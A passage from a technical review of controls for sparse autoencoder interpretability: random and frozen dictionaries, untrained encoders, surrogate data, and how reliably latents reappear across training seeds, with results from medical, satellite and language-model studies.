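A rough calculation shows that even a random direction can have a statistically significant association with a diagnosis. Suppose that the 2,048 dimensions of an embedding vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that scans preceding a certain diagnosis lie 3 units further along one direction. Along a random direction, the two groups of scans typically differ by 3/√2048, or about 0.07 standard deviations. But the best of 8,192 random directions will show a difference of about 0.25. If 1,000 of 15,331 scans precede the diagnosis, this difference is more than seven standard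 errors from zero, enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold for all 604,185 tests in the CT study.

The strength of the link is more informative than its p-value. When the embeddings vary along 2,048 directions, the best of 8,192 random directions has an AUROC of only 0.57, compared with 0.98 for the true direction. If the embeddings vary along only 50 directions, the best random one reaches about 0.86. A random dictionary is therefore a much stronger baseline when the embeddings have few effective dimensions.

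### Four controls

Researchers use four kinds of control to find out which part of the procedure a result depends on.

| Control | What changes | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-decoder baseline | The dictionary is random | Embeddings, width, sparsity, training of the SAE encoder | Do the learned directions matter? |
| Random directions or raw dimensions | No SAE training at all | Embeddings | Are latents better than arbitrary axes? |
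| Untrained encoder | The foundation model has random weights | Architecture, inputs, SAE training | Did pretraining matter? |
| Surrogate data | Random normal vectors replace the embeddings | Mean and covariance of the embeddings, SAE training | Is there sparse structure beyond correlations between dimensions? |

Frozen-decoder and random-direction baselines are easy to confuse. In a frozen-decoder baseline, the SAE encoder still learns which random directions to combine for each input. In a random-direction baseline, the researcher projects each embedding onto the directions without training an encoder and keeps the largest values.

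If a latent does no better than a control, its link to the label may still be real, but the result doesn't support the claim that the SAE has isolated a concept, because many arbitrary directions would have done as well.

### Frozen dictionaries on language models

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares fully trained SAEs with three partly random versions on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first version has a frozen decoder. The second has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third freezes the encoder weights and trains only the thresholds and the decoder.

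The table below gives results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, with an average of 160 active per token. The classification columns show the accuracy of a classifier that uses the best one or five latents to recognise a property such as a text's topic or language, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping latent activations can change one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

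| SAE | Variance explained | One latent | Five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen SAE encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The researchers conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close in classification but is far behind in reconstruction and editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE in editing but is well behind in classification. In a deeper layer, the frozen decoder fell further behind in classification with one latent, scoring 0.730 compared with 0.806 for the trained SAE. Across both models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, classified significantly better with one latent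 in 21, and edited significantly better in 20. With only three seeds per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). This lets each latent move a long way towards a useful feature. The researchers correctly calculate that a random start is extremely unlikely to have a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature, but a latent can be useful without being that close. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine of about 0.31 with a new direction, and the SAE then explained 0.691 of the variance. Completely freezing the same kind of random decoder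 cut this to 0.430. Much of the soft-frozen SAE's success therefore probably comes from training its decoder directions.

Some of the near-ties also occur because the test leaves little room for scores to differ. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance, and its latents classified no better than guessing. It still had an editing score of 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. A score of about 0.49 on that model therefore doesn't show that an SAE works, and most of the frozen versions there scored close to that.

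A language model described each of 200 latents from passages that activated it, then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages would activate it. Its accuracy averaged 0.90 for a trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen SAE encoder, where random weights determine what each latent responds to, about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7. Training may therefore contribute little to a latent that has a sensible description.

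### Frozen dictionaries on satellite embeddings

Benson and colleagues ran the same kind of control on embeddings from frozen foundation models, so their study is closer to the CT case. They used two sets of satellite embeddings, AlphaEarth (64 dimensions) and Tessera (128 dimensions). Their main SAEs had 1,024 latents with an average of 16 active per pixel, and the frozen-decoder baseline had the same width and sparsity.

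| Embeddings | Unexplained, trained SAE | Unexplained, frozen decoder | Unexplained, 16 principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 2.7% | 22% | 30% |
| Tessera | 8.4% | 47% | 48% |

The frozen decoder left about eight times as much variance unexplained as the trained dictionary on AlphaEarth, and nearly six times as much on Tessera. It still beat principal component analysis on AlphaEarth, because it can use a different set of 16 directions for each pixel, while principal component analysis uses the same components for every pixel.

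However, training made almost no difference to concept alignment. Benson and colleagues sorted the classes in 14 published maps into 20 groups, such as water and cropland, and counted a latent as aligned with a group if its folded AUROC for any class in the group was at least 0.65. A typical raw dimension of AlphaEarth was aligned with 12 groups. In the trained SAE, 88 per cent of latents were aligned with at most one group, compared with 89 per cent in the SAE with the frozen decoder. The trained SAE's figure is therefore weak evidence that each of its latents had a single meaning.

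The explanation is that latents are rarely active. If a latent has the same strength whenever it is active, and is active on a share p of a class's pixels and a share q of the others, its AUROC is 0.5 + (p − q)/2. For an AUROC of at least 0.65, p must exceed q by at least 30 percentage points. But with 16 of 1,024 latents active per pixel, the average latent is active on only 1.6 per cent of pixels. Even a latent active on a tenth of all forest pixels and no others would score only 0.55 for forest. The 88 per cent is made up of the 80 per cent of latents aligned with no group and the 8 per cent aligned with exactly one.

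Sparsity also explains the fine spatial scale of the latents. The median latent's activations stayed correlated over 20 to 33 kilometres in trained SAEs and 23 kilometres in the frozen-decoder SAE, compared with 1,240 kilometres for a raw embedding dimension. Training did help slightly at a lower matching threshold of 0.60, where 140 map classes matched at least one latent in the trained SAE, compared with 129 in the frozen-decoder SAE, but this comes from one run of each.

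Benson and colleagues used each pixel's distance from the training pixels to predict where a tree-height model would make large errors in a new region. Measuring distance between SAE activations instead of raw embeddings raised the median rank correlation between distance and error by 0.17 on AlphaEarth and 0.21 on Tessera. A random sparse code raised it by only 0.07 on Tessera but matched the SAE on AlphaEarth, so the AlphaEarth improvement is not evidence that learned concepts help.

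Even a trained dictionary that reconstructs well may miss most of the real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a test on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. When every direction was equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent, but only 43 per cent when some directions were much rarer than others, and most of those it missed were rare. This is discouraging for anyone looking for rare disease signs, although real embeddings may be easier or harder than these vectors.

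### Single latents against random directions

A researcher looking for one particular concept needs a good individual latent more than a good reconstruction. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) tested individual latents on the eligibility criteria of 1,000 clinical trials, in which experts had marked 167 attributes such as pregnancy, allergy and alcohol abuse. Shen compared the 65,536 latents of an existing SAE on a layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 65,536 random directions and with the layer's 4,096 raw dimensions, or neurons. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single latent, direction or neuron on half of the trials and scored it on the other half using F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect detection.

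| Candidates | Mean F1 | Attributes with F1 above 0.5 | Attributes with F1 above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.399 | 58 | 28 |
| Random directions | 0.221 | 19 | 4 |
| Neurons | 0.137 | 5 | 0 |

The difference of 0.18 between latents and random directions had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.22. There were as many random directions as latents, so neither set had more chances to match an attribute. Shen kept only the 24 largest values per token for the latents and random directions, and the 2 largest for the neurons, so that roughly the same fraction of each set was active. But a raw embedding spreads information over many dimensions, and keeping 2 of 4,096 discards most of it. The neurons' score is therefore weak evidence of how much information a raw dimension carries when a researcher keeps its full value.

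The advantage of SAE latents over random directions was much smaller for prediction. Shen fitted classifiers on many latents or directions at once to predict whether a trial would finish or stop early. Balanced accuracy was 64.8 per cent with SAE latents and 62.9 per cent with random directions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random directions together retain most of the information in an embedding, so a classifier can combine them even when no single direction corresponds to a concept.

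Shen also had a language model name the selected latents and directions, and a second one check the names against new passages. The names passed for 46 per cent of the latents and 20 per cent of the random directions. When the passages included weak activations, the rates fell to 25 and 4 per cent. Some of the gap is due to screening, because the latents came from a pool whose names had already passed a similar check, while the random directions came from an unscreened pool of 38,115. The comparison on the 167 attributes doesn't have this problem, because Shen searched the whole dictionary for it.

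SAEs also clearly outperformed a random encoder in a retrieval study. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match items such as formal mathematical statements, giving more weight to rare latents. To check whether this weighting alone explained the results, the researchers replaced the SAE encoder with a random one of the same width (131,072) and nearly the same average number of active latents. Their criterion, set in advance, was that the SAE be significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. They ended up running 17, and the SAE was ahead on 16. On formal mathematics, it led by 0.10 to 0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The random code did worse than the original dense vectors in every comparison, so sparsity by itself was harmful here.

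Another random control compares the effect of one latent with the effects of others in the same SAE. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* applies it to a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings that option prices suggest. Five families of concepts recurred when the SAE was retrained. The researchers altered single latents and compared the change in the forecast with the change from altering randomly chosen latents. Only the family for moneyness (how an option's agreed price compares with the current market price) had a larger effect than random latents, at 4.49 times the baseline (p < 0.001). The other families had no more effect than random latents, even though four quantities, including the current price level, could be predicted from the SAE's activations with R² between 0.27 and 0.49.

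This control tests whether the network uses a concept. A latent for the price level could still be useful to someone studying the data, who only needs the embedding to contain the concept. In a separate test of combinations of latents, one pair of families beat the random pairs at p = 0.030, which means that about 8 or 9 of the 300 random pairs did at least as well. Five families form ten pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would require p = 0.005.

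### Untrained encoders and the dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers who study neural networks should run their whole analysis on a network known to have learned nothing, and treat whatever they find there as the baseline. The title refers to a similar check from 2009, when neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Small regions of the scan appeared to respond because the neuroscientists had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of locations.

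The salmon's activity would have disappeared after a correction for multiple tests. A random network is a harder problem because the link between its embeddings and a label can be strong and real. The proposed test draws B sets of random weights, repeats the analysis on each, and counts the number b of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), the same formula as for shuffled labels, but here the labels stay in place and the null hypothesis is that the trained network is no better than a random one.

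The researchers applied the test to classifiers trained on the layers of BERT, a language model, using 100 sets of random weights for comparison. When the task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. A random network can do well on such tasks because the words themselves contain much of the information needed, and random layers preserve it.

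To locate this information more precisely, another experiment used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's word embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through layers with random weights lowered it to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Keeping the word embeddings and randomising the rest therefore shows what the later layers add. If the control had randomised every weight, the comparison would also have attributed the embeddings' contribution to those layers.

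Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of the same models with random weights. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then judged whether marked words in new passages fitted it. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random models as for trained ones. When the researchers gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, the scores fell to near chance. The descriptions' success therefore depends on consistent structure in the input, which even a random network can preserve.

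The latents of trained and random models still differed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spread across different words. In trained models the spread grew with depth, which is consistent with later layers holding more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low, so many latents responded to only one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe.

The result doesn't hold for every model. Bricken and colleagues had found that descriptions clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs found far more structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces, need not be rare in the way a particular word is. Such a concept also depends on how the pieces are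 arranged, and random layers are less likely to turn that arrangement into a simple direction.

### Surrogate data

Surrogate embeddings are generated without running any inputs through the encoder. A researcher computes the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of the real embeddings, finds a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, and generates each surrogate as m + Lε, where ε is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The surrogates have the same correlations between dimensions as the real embeddings, so principal component analysis explains the same share of their variance. But they have no clusters and no features that are usually absent and occasionally strong. If an SAE reconstructs them as well as the real embeddings with the same number of active latents, its reconstruction accuracy on the real embeddings is not evidence of sparse concepts.

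Heap and colleagues ran a simpler version with random normal data that matched the mean and variance but not the correlations. SAEs reached a given accuracy with a much sparser code on artificial data made from sparse features than on the random data. The gap was smaller for real word vectors, and part of it may come from correlations alone, since correlated dimensions are easier to compress than independent ones. Testing this would require random data that matches the full covariance.

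When they then passed both kinds of artificial data through a small network with random weights, the gap nearly closed, because even the random normal data had become easy to encode sparsely. This could explain why Wesp and colleagues obtained accurate reconstructions from an untrained encoder. Surrogates should therefore replace the embeddings rather than the encoder's inputs, because the encoder can add sparse structure even to noise.

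Surrogate embeddings don't belong to any patient, so they can't be compared with diagnoses. They test whether using an SAE on a collection is justified at all, while the other controls can test a particular latent.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Reconstruction requires the whole dictionary to fit the data, and trained SAEs reconstructed better than frozen dictionaries in every comparison. Choosing the single best of 73,728 latents for a broad topic requires only one good match, which a large random dictionary can often contain. The random code did badly at retrieval, which uses many latents at once without training a classifier to recombine them.

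The choice of score matters too, especially for rare concepts. Suppose 5 per cent of documents mention an allergy. A random direction that is active in 60 per cent of those documents and 30 per cent of the others has an AUROC of 0.65, which looks respectable, but its F1 is only 0.16 because nearly all its detections are false alarms. A latent active in 60 per cent and 2 per cent, respectively, has an AUROC of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.61. Shen's use of F1 on specific clinical attributes therefore favours precise latents much more than a test of whether a text is in French or German would. Benson and colleagues' count has the opposite weakness, since any sufficiently sparse code scores well.

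### Making the comparison fair

A random dictionary should have the same number of working latents as the SAE, not just the same nominal width. Benson and colleagues counted 974 latents in the frozen-decoder baseline that separated at least one class slightly better than chance, and 672 in the trained SAE. The difference would be far greater in the CT study, where 343 of the 8,192 image latents remained. A set of 8,192 random directions would have 24 times as many chances to match a diagnosis. In the calculation at the start of this section, the groups differ by about 0.19 standard deviations along the best of 343 random directions and 0.25 along the best of 8,192.

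The control should also match the trained autoencoder in how often each latent is active, because both AUROC and F1 depend on these rates. Matching the average rate is not enough, since the average can be the same even when some latents are active on half of all scans and others on almost none. A researcher can pair every latent with a random direction and set the direction's threshold so that it is active on the same share of scans.

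Random directions also do better when their covariance matches the data's. In the Gemma results above, the researchers drew the frozen decoder's directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, and the decoder explained 57 per cent of the variance. With evenly spread directions, it explained only 43 per cent. The same change made the frozen SAE encoder much worse, so it is best to try both distributions. Shen's random directions were evenly spread, and matching the covariance might have narrowed the gap.

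The control and the trained SAE should go through identical steps after the dictionary, including pooling, choosing the best latent and any screening of names. The researcher should also draw many random dictionaries. To test a CT latent linked to liver cancer, they could generate 1,000 sets of 343 matched random directions, record the highest AUROC for liver cancer in each set, and count how many sets equal or beat the candidate. This takes little compute because the embeddings are already stored. Untrained encoders take far more, because each set of random weights requires processing every scan again and training another SAE. At least 19 untrained encoders are needed to reach a p-value of 0.05.

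## Retraining with new seeds and matching the latents

To check whether a second training run would produce the same latent, a researcher retrains the SAE on the same embeddings with a new random seed and looks for that latent in the new dictionary. Shuffled labels and random dictionaries can't show this because they both test a latent from an existing dictionary.

A new seed usually changes both the starting weights and the order of the training data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, varied only the starting weights and trained every SAE on the same data in the same order. Their results show how much the latents can differ because of the starting weights alone, and changing the data order would probably add to the differences.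 Because a new seed doesn't change which patients are in the collection, a latent that returns with every seed may still depend on that particular set of patients. Checking that would require retraining on other patients.

The latents of an SAE have no natural order. Rearranging the rows of the encoder matrix E and the columns of the decoder matrix D in the same way gives an SAE with the same reconstructions, although latent 17 may now be latent 4,206. Two runs that learned identical dictionaries would still have their latents in different orders, so a researcher has to match the latents before comparing them.

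### Matching by direction

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two latents' decoder directions. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Many studies count a cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. This is a fairly loose standard, because it allows angles of up to about 46 degrees. Two latents that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can be at right angles to each other.

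There are two common ways to choose the pairs. Best match pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar one in the second, so several latents can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every latent a different partner and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The two methods can produce different pairs, as in this example with two latents in each run.

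| | New latent 1 | New latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old latent 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Old latent 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Best match pairs both old latents with new latent 1, so both count as recurring. One-to-one matching pairs old latent 1 with new latent 2 and old latent 2 with new latent 1, because that gives the higher total similarity (0.6 + 0.8 rather than 0.9 + 0.1). Old latent 1 then falls below the 0.7 threshold, even though the new dictionary contains a close copy of it. Best match is therefore the better rule for checking a particular candidate. One-to-one matching is better for comparing whole dictionaries, because one broad latent can't count as the match for several narrow ones.

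The choice of rule seems to matter little in practice. The sets of matched latents that Gerasimov and colleagues obtained with the two rules overlapped by 97.8 per cent, and the share of matched latents in Paulo and Belrose's study barely changed. How a match is defined matters more. Paulo and Belrose also compare the rows of the SAE encoder, which determine what each latent responds to. They count a latent as shared only if it has the same partner in both comparisons and both cosines are at least 0.7.

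### How high a cosine can chance produce?

Suppose a latent's direction is compared with F random directions in d dimensions. Each cosine has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/d, and is roughly normal when d is large. The probability that one cosine exceeds t is then roughly exp(−dt²/2), so about F × exp(−dt²/2) of the random directions will exceed t. The best match should be near the value of t at which this number falls to 1, which is

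t ≈ √(2 ln F / d)

The table gives this value for a dictionary of 16,384 random directions. The formula overestimates it when there are few dimensions, so the third column gives the median best cosine from a more exact calculation.

| Dimensions (d) | √(2 ln F / d) | Median best cosine | Chance that the best cosine is at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.16 | 0.14 | practically zero |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 1 in 1.4 million |
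| 20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 96% |

A threshold of 0.7 is more than four times the formula's chance level in 768 dimensions, but only 1.3 times that level in 64. Chance alone will almost never produce a match in either case. But a cosine of 0.5, which would be strong evidence of a relationship in 768 dimensions, would be no evidence in 64, so a slight real resemblance can reach 0.7 much more easily in 64 dimensions.

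With 20 dimensions the threshold is useless, because nearly every random direction has a match. The same could happen with large embeddings if they vary mainly along a few directions, so the embedding's nominal size is not enough to judge a threshold. A researcher can measure the chance level by matching the trained dictionary to random dictionaries whose directions have the same covariance as the embeddings.

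### Reappearance probability

A comparison of two runs gives only a yes or no for each latent. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate how often a latent returns:

1. Train N + 1 SAEs that differ only in their seeds, and choose one as the anchor.
2. For each latent in the anchor, find its best match in each of the other N SAEs.
3. Count the SAEs in which the best cosine is at least 0.7. Call this number X.
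4. Estimate the latent's reappearance probability as X/N.

If the seeds are independent, X follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

Few researchers train enough SAEs to estimate this well for a single latent. Five seeds give only four comparisons with the anchor. The table shows the most favourable case, in which the latent returns every time.

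| SAEs trained | Comparisons | 95% confidence interval if the latent always returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 16% to 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 40% to 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 66% to 100% |
| 20 | 19 | 82% to 100% |
| 96 | 95 | 96% to 100% |

With only four comparisons, a latent that returns in all of them could still have a reappearance probability below 50 per cent, and one that never returns could have a probability as high as 60 per cent. Checking many candidates makes the problem worse. Among 100 latents that each return half the time, about six would return in all four comparisons and look stable. To show at the 5 per cent level that a latent's reappearance probability is above 95 per cent, a researcher would need to see it return in all of 59 comparisons, which requires training 60 SAEs.

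Training 60 SAEs is more practical for pooled embeddings than it sounds. Holland and colleagues trained each SAE on at most 2 million vectors, counting repeats, so 60 such runs would process at most 120 million. Gerasimov and colleagues used 1 billion for a single SAE of similar size.

### Measured rates

Paulo and Belrose studied the internal activations of language models, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Two other studies used medical records. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, used a model that treats a patient's history as a sequence of coded events, such as test results and prescriptions. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, designed an SAE for intensive care records, in which each latent covers certain clinical variables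 over certain periods.

| Study | Model | One vector for each | Latents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | token | 131,000 | 30% shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | token | 32,768 | 42% shared by two runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | token | 16,384 | mean reappearance about 0.75 over 96 runs |
| Sainsbury and colleagues | clinical sequence model | coded event | 3,072 | 21% reproducible over three runs |
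| Yeo and colleagues | intensive care models | variable at one time | 1,280 | mean decoder cosine 0.724 |

These figures aren't directly comparable. The average reappearance probability is the share of one run's latents that a second run also contains, on average, so the GPT-2 figure of 0.75 measures roughly the same thing as the 30 per cent for Llama. But Llama is a much larger model, its SAE had eight times as many latents, and Paulo and Belrose required the encoder rows to match too. The figure from Yeo and colleagues is an average cosine, not a share of latents. If half the latents had a cosine of 0.95 and half had 0.50, the average would be almost the same as if every latent had 0.72.

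Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that their figure is lower than Llama's because their 14.5-million-parameter model is smaller and has a narrower vocabulary. The first reason is doubtful, since Paulo and Belrose found that smaller models tend to share more latents between runs. The figure would also be lower if it counts only latents found in all three runs. Whatever the explanation, the lower figure limits what anyone can conclude from a particular latent. In one of Sainsbury and colleagues' hospital datasets, the strongest predictor of death was a latent for a high white blood cell count together with raised troponin, a sign of heart damage, but they describe individual latents like this as illustrations, not robust biomarkers.

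An average rate also hides large differences between latents. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in each of the other eight runs, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all of them. The actual share was about 35 per cent, so some latents must return in nearly every run and others in almost none. In the GPT-2 experiment, many latents returned in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. Gerasimov and colleagues give two slightly different sets of figures for this setting. One has 52 per cent of latents stable and 10 per cent unstable, and the other has 45 and 8 per cent.

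The share of unstable latents also varies widely with the setting. It ranged from 0.5 to 47 per cent across three language models, several layers and three dictionary sizes. For one layer of GPT-2, it ranged from 0.3 to 12 per cent depending on the type of SAE and its sparsity, for reasons discussed in the next section.

### What the unstable latents are like

In GPT-2, unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling more than meaning. A language model wrote a description of each latent. Among the descriptions that worked reasonably well, 39 per cent of those for unstable latents mentioned a "substring", compared with 11 per cent of those for stable latents.

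Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off groups of latents. Removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the larger number more than made up for the unstable latents firing less often. This is only partly reassuring for someone looking for disease signs, because a rare sign may contribute little to the reconstruction but still matter a great deal to the patients who have it, and a latent for it is likely to be one of the less stable ones.

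A latent with a convincing description may still not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict which passages would activate the latent. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with it and responded to short fragments inside longer words.

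Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions could still score highly, in line with Heap and colleagues' results. But most latents were unstable over a wide range of matching thresholds, whereas a large share of the trained model's latents remained stable over the same range. For GPT-2, stability therefore revealed the missing pretraining when description scores did not. A stable latent isn't necessarily meaningful, though, because a latent that responds to a scanner's mark on an image could return with every seed.

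All the studies in the table used many vectors per document or patient, so their rates may not apply to pooled embeddings, which provide much less data. Holland and colleagues trained their image SAE on only 15,331 vectors, so 0.75 would be an optimistic guess for the reappearance rate of its latents until someone measures it.

### Stable scores for encoders, unstable scores for cell types

Vilars and colleagues did use one vector for each image, which was a small patch of tissue. They trained five SAEs for each of 11 encoders. Their measure, BioScore, finds the group of latents that best follows the activity of a cell type's marker genes, penalizes the group if it also follows other cell types, and averages the results over 52 cell types.

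They searched each run afresh for the group that best followed the cell type, rather than matching latents between runs. This is often closer to what a researcher needs to know, which is whether every run produces some latent for a given kind of cell, whatever the latent's direction. But the search needs an external measurement, so it can't show whether a latent with no known meaning reappears in another run.

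The overall scores varied little across the five seeds, with a standard deviation between 0.003 and 0.014 for each encoder. By comparison, encoders trained on pathology images scored 0.126 higher on average than those trained on ordinary photographs. Every pathology encoder scored higher than every ordinary one, whichever of their seeds were compared.

Scores for single cell types were much less steady, with an average standard deviation of 0.025. They varied most for CHIEF, one of the pathology encoders, on the hormone-producing islet cells of the pancreas. Its scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.43, apparently because only some runs developed a latent dedicated to these cells. A researcher who used one seed could have concluded either that CHIEF represents islet cells fairly well or that it barely represents them.

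The encoder rankings show the same difference. For the overall score, the rankings from two seeds had an average Kendall correlation of 0.83, so about 91 per cent of encoder pairs were in the same order with both seeds. For a single cell type the average was 0.52, or 76 per cent of pairs, and for T helper 17 cells it was only 0.18.

BioScore varies less between seeds than the scores for individual cell types, mostly because it averages them. If the 52 scores varied independently between seeds, each with a standard deviation of 0.025, their weighted average would have a standard deviation of about 0.005. A steady BioScore therefore doesn't show that the result for each cell type is steady, and Vilars and colleagues recommend averaging over seeds before drawing conclusions about any one cell type.

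### Comparing activations instead of directions

A permutation test uses only a latent's activations, so if latents from two runs have the same activation on every scan, they will have the same p-value even if their directions differ. For finding links with diagnoses, similar activations therefore matter more than similar directions.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure the similarity of two latents' activations, h and g, as

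ρ = E[hg] / √(E[h²] E[g²])

where E means the average over inputs. If the two activations are always proportional, ρ is 1, and if the latents are never active together, it is 0. They prove that two latents can have identical directions and a ρ of 0, or directions at right angles and a ρ of 1, even in SAEs that reconstruct their inputs perfectly.

For example, one run might have a single latent for abdominal fluid, while another has two latents with that same direction, one active when the liver is scarred and the other when it isn't. If the scarred-liver latent accounts for 80 per cent of the original latent's total squared activation and the other for 20 per cent, their activation similarities with the original are √0.8 and √0.2, or about 0.89 and 0.45. Comparing directions would give a cosine of 1 for both and wouldn't show that each covers only some of the patients.

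Activation similarity has its own chance level. Two unrelated latents that are each active on 12 per cent of scans, always at the same strength, have a ρ of about 0.12. If each is active on half the scans, ρ is about 0.5. Shuffling one latent's activations among the scans gives an estimate of the chance level for any particular pair.

Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport to handle latents that split or merge between runs. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. Moving weight from a latent in one run to a latent in the other has a transport cost of 2(1 − ρ) per unit. The method moves all the weight from the first dictionary to the second at the lowest total cost, with a small penalty that spreads the weight over more pairs.

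They tried this on a very small language model whose activations have 64 dimensions. In each of two runs, one latent responded to words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". The method moved 98.75 per cent of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the second latent's weight. The second latent therefore covers nearly everything the first does and also has other activity, which a yes-or-no match would not show.

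The results depend on the choice of inputs, since the same two latents may agree on one kind of text and not on another. They also depend on the penalty and on competition among latents for the available weight. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that a large shared fraction doesn't prove two latents mean the same thing.

In three larger language models, weakly active latents again differed most between runs. They held about 10 per cent of the total weight but accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the cost, while the strongest latents held about half the weight and accounted for only 16 to 29 per cent.

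The choice of seeds can matter even for averages over a whole dictionary. In the smallest model, SAEs from different seeds differed slightly more on stories about families than on stories about animals, with a difference in cost of 0.026. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.023 to 0.030 when it allowed only for the choice of stories, and 0.016 to 0.037 when it allowed instead for the choice of five seeds.

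### Removing a latent and its match

Two latents could also count as the same if removing either one had the same effect on the encoder. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this on the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. The SAEs used the vectors for individual image patches in one layer, not pooled embeddings.

Li subtracted a latent's contribution from every patch vector, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change in the encoder's output. Li then did the same with the latent's one-to-one match from another seed. The error is the squared difference between the two changes divided by the squared size of the first change, with both summed over 500 images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the same direction but by half as much has an error of exactly 0.25, so it passes.

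For each combination of encoder, layer and dictionary width, Li trained five SAEs and matched 128 latents from each to latents in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs.

| Encoder and layer | Pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that pass | Latents that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% | 50 of 640 (8%) |
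| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% | 211 of 640 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half width | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% | 368 of 640 (58%) |

Every pair that passed had both a decoder cosine and an encoder cosine above 0.7, but between 11 and 41 per cent of the pairs with both cosines that high still failed. Here too, some latents were far more reliable than others. In DINOv2's layer 6, 1 in 13 latents passed in all four other SAEs. If every latent had the same 12 per cent chance of passing in each SAE, only about 1 in 5,000 would have passed in all four.

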